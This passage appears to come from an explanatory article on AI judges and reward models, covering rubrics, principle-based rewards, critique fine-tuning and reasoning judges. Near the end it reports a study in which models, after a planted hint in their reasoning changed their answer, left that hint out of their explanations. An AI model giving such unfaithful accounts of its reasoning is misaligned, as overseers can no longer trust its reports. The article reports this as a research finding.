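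Asking untrained judges for principles barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy on hard chat pairs, which went from 76.1% to 75.9%, but raised the weaker Gemma-2-27B's from 59.1% to 64.0%. Both models did better with principles that the researchers had kept because they led to correct scores, but that selection required knowing the right answers.

A developer can also name the criterion for the judge. "Which answer is better?" is hard to settle when one is safer and the other kinder, whereas "Does this answer warn about the risk?" has a clear answer for each. Annotators in the *LMUnit* experiment agreed far more once they had such questions. *RLBFF* (2025) trains reward models on this kind of question. The model gets a prompt, an answer and one principle, and says whether the answer satisfies it. The reward is

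$$r = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a 90% chance of "yes" gives a score of 2.20 and a 60% chance gives 0.41, so the score reflects how sure the judge is. Someone still has to decide which principle matters most.

Judges may also apply different standards to different pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had AI judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time, with every pair shown in both orders. On difficult pairs, even the most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts 25% of the time. Having a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair cut such conflicts by 16.1%, which would lower a 25% rate to about 21%.

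Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also stop the judge from revising its reasons. Their judges compared summaries labelled as the work of a language model or of older software, and the labels, even false ones, shifted both verdicts and explanations. To reduce this effect, the researchers had each judge first write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. The judge then scored the summaries using only the locked notes, and finally ranked them. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels, though not necessarily more accurate.

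Clearer criteria can similarly raise agreement without improving the verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement among five judges. On one dataset, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale similar to kappa, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither measure improved enough to meet the researchers' preset targets.

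### Training on machine-written reasons

DeepSeek-GRM's developers had models write principles and critiques for pairs with known labels, and kept the ones whose scores agreed with the label. They left out pairs that the models always got right, because those were too easy. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM on this text, then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 when it scored the best answer highest and −1 when it didn't.

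Skipping the fine-tuning on critiques lowered the final result from 69.9 to 68.7. The preference labels were the same either way, so training on written reasons helped the judge learn more from the labels but didn't correct any of them. It could even reinforce a wrong label. If a label wrongly favours the friendly rice answer, the filter keeps critiques that praise its tone and discards those that fault it for omitting the toxin.

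The developers included the correct choice in the prompt for some critiques. The model sometimes took shortcuts when given this hint, especially on reasoning tasks, much as a person might when defending a choice already made. The critiques written with the hint were still useful, but less so than the others. Before reinforcement learning, removing them lowered the score from 68.8 to 68.0, while removing the others lowered it to 67.4.

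*EnGRICH* (2026) instead extracts general criteria from human critiques and uses those criteria to reward a judge's critiques on other data that has only labels. This produced consistent gains on seven benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to collect written points from raters even if writing them doesn't improve the raters' own choices.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges trained to reason first matched the test labels better than judges trained without reasoning. The same AI model produced the test labels and the training data, so the result shows that the reasoning judges imitate that model better, including any biases it has.

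### What carries over to people

A model's written reasons become part of its input when it chooses a label, whereas a person can list considerations and then ignore them. A benefit found in AI judges may therefore shrink or disappear with human raters. The harm from a poor critique may also shrink, because a person can still reread the answers and go with an earlier impression.

Less skilled raters, whether human or AI, may generally benefit less from writing reasons first. Writing reasons misled the art novices and the weaker judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment more than it misled their more capable counterparts. But thinking helped even a small model, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen from 46.6% to 60.1% on hard chat pairs. That model had been trained extensively to reason, unlike an untrained rater who is given a form to fill in.

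The drawbacks of having people list considerations first don't apply to AI raters. A model doesn't tire, so its thousandth list needn't be worse than its first, and thinking at most tripled the computation in most of Jayarao and colleagues' tests. But people differ in their knowledge and mistakes, so labels from more people are more useful than repeated labels from one model.

The same difference could explain why debate helped crowd workers in Cicero but often made AI judges less consistent. Copies of the same model are unlikely to contribute facts that the others lack. When Feng and colleagues had copies of a small Qwen model argue in different roles, the rate of conflicting verdicts on easy pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4%.

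Even when written reasoning affects a model's choice, the model's later explanation may not mention that effect. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a hint in a model's reasoning that led it to omit an item it would normally have listed, then asked the model why the item was missing. Its explanations tended to leave out the hint.

A developer could test a form cheaply on AI judges before paying people to use it. The test would quickly show, for example, whether one wording favours longer answers. But Reiter and colleagues found that models react more strongly than people to the design of a labelling task, so a form that fails with AI judges might still work with human raters.
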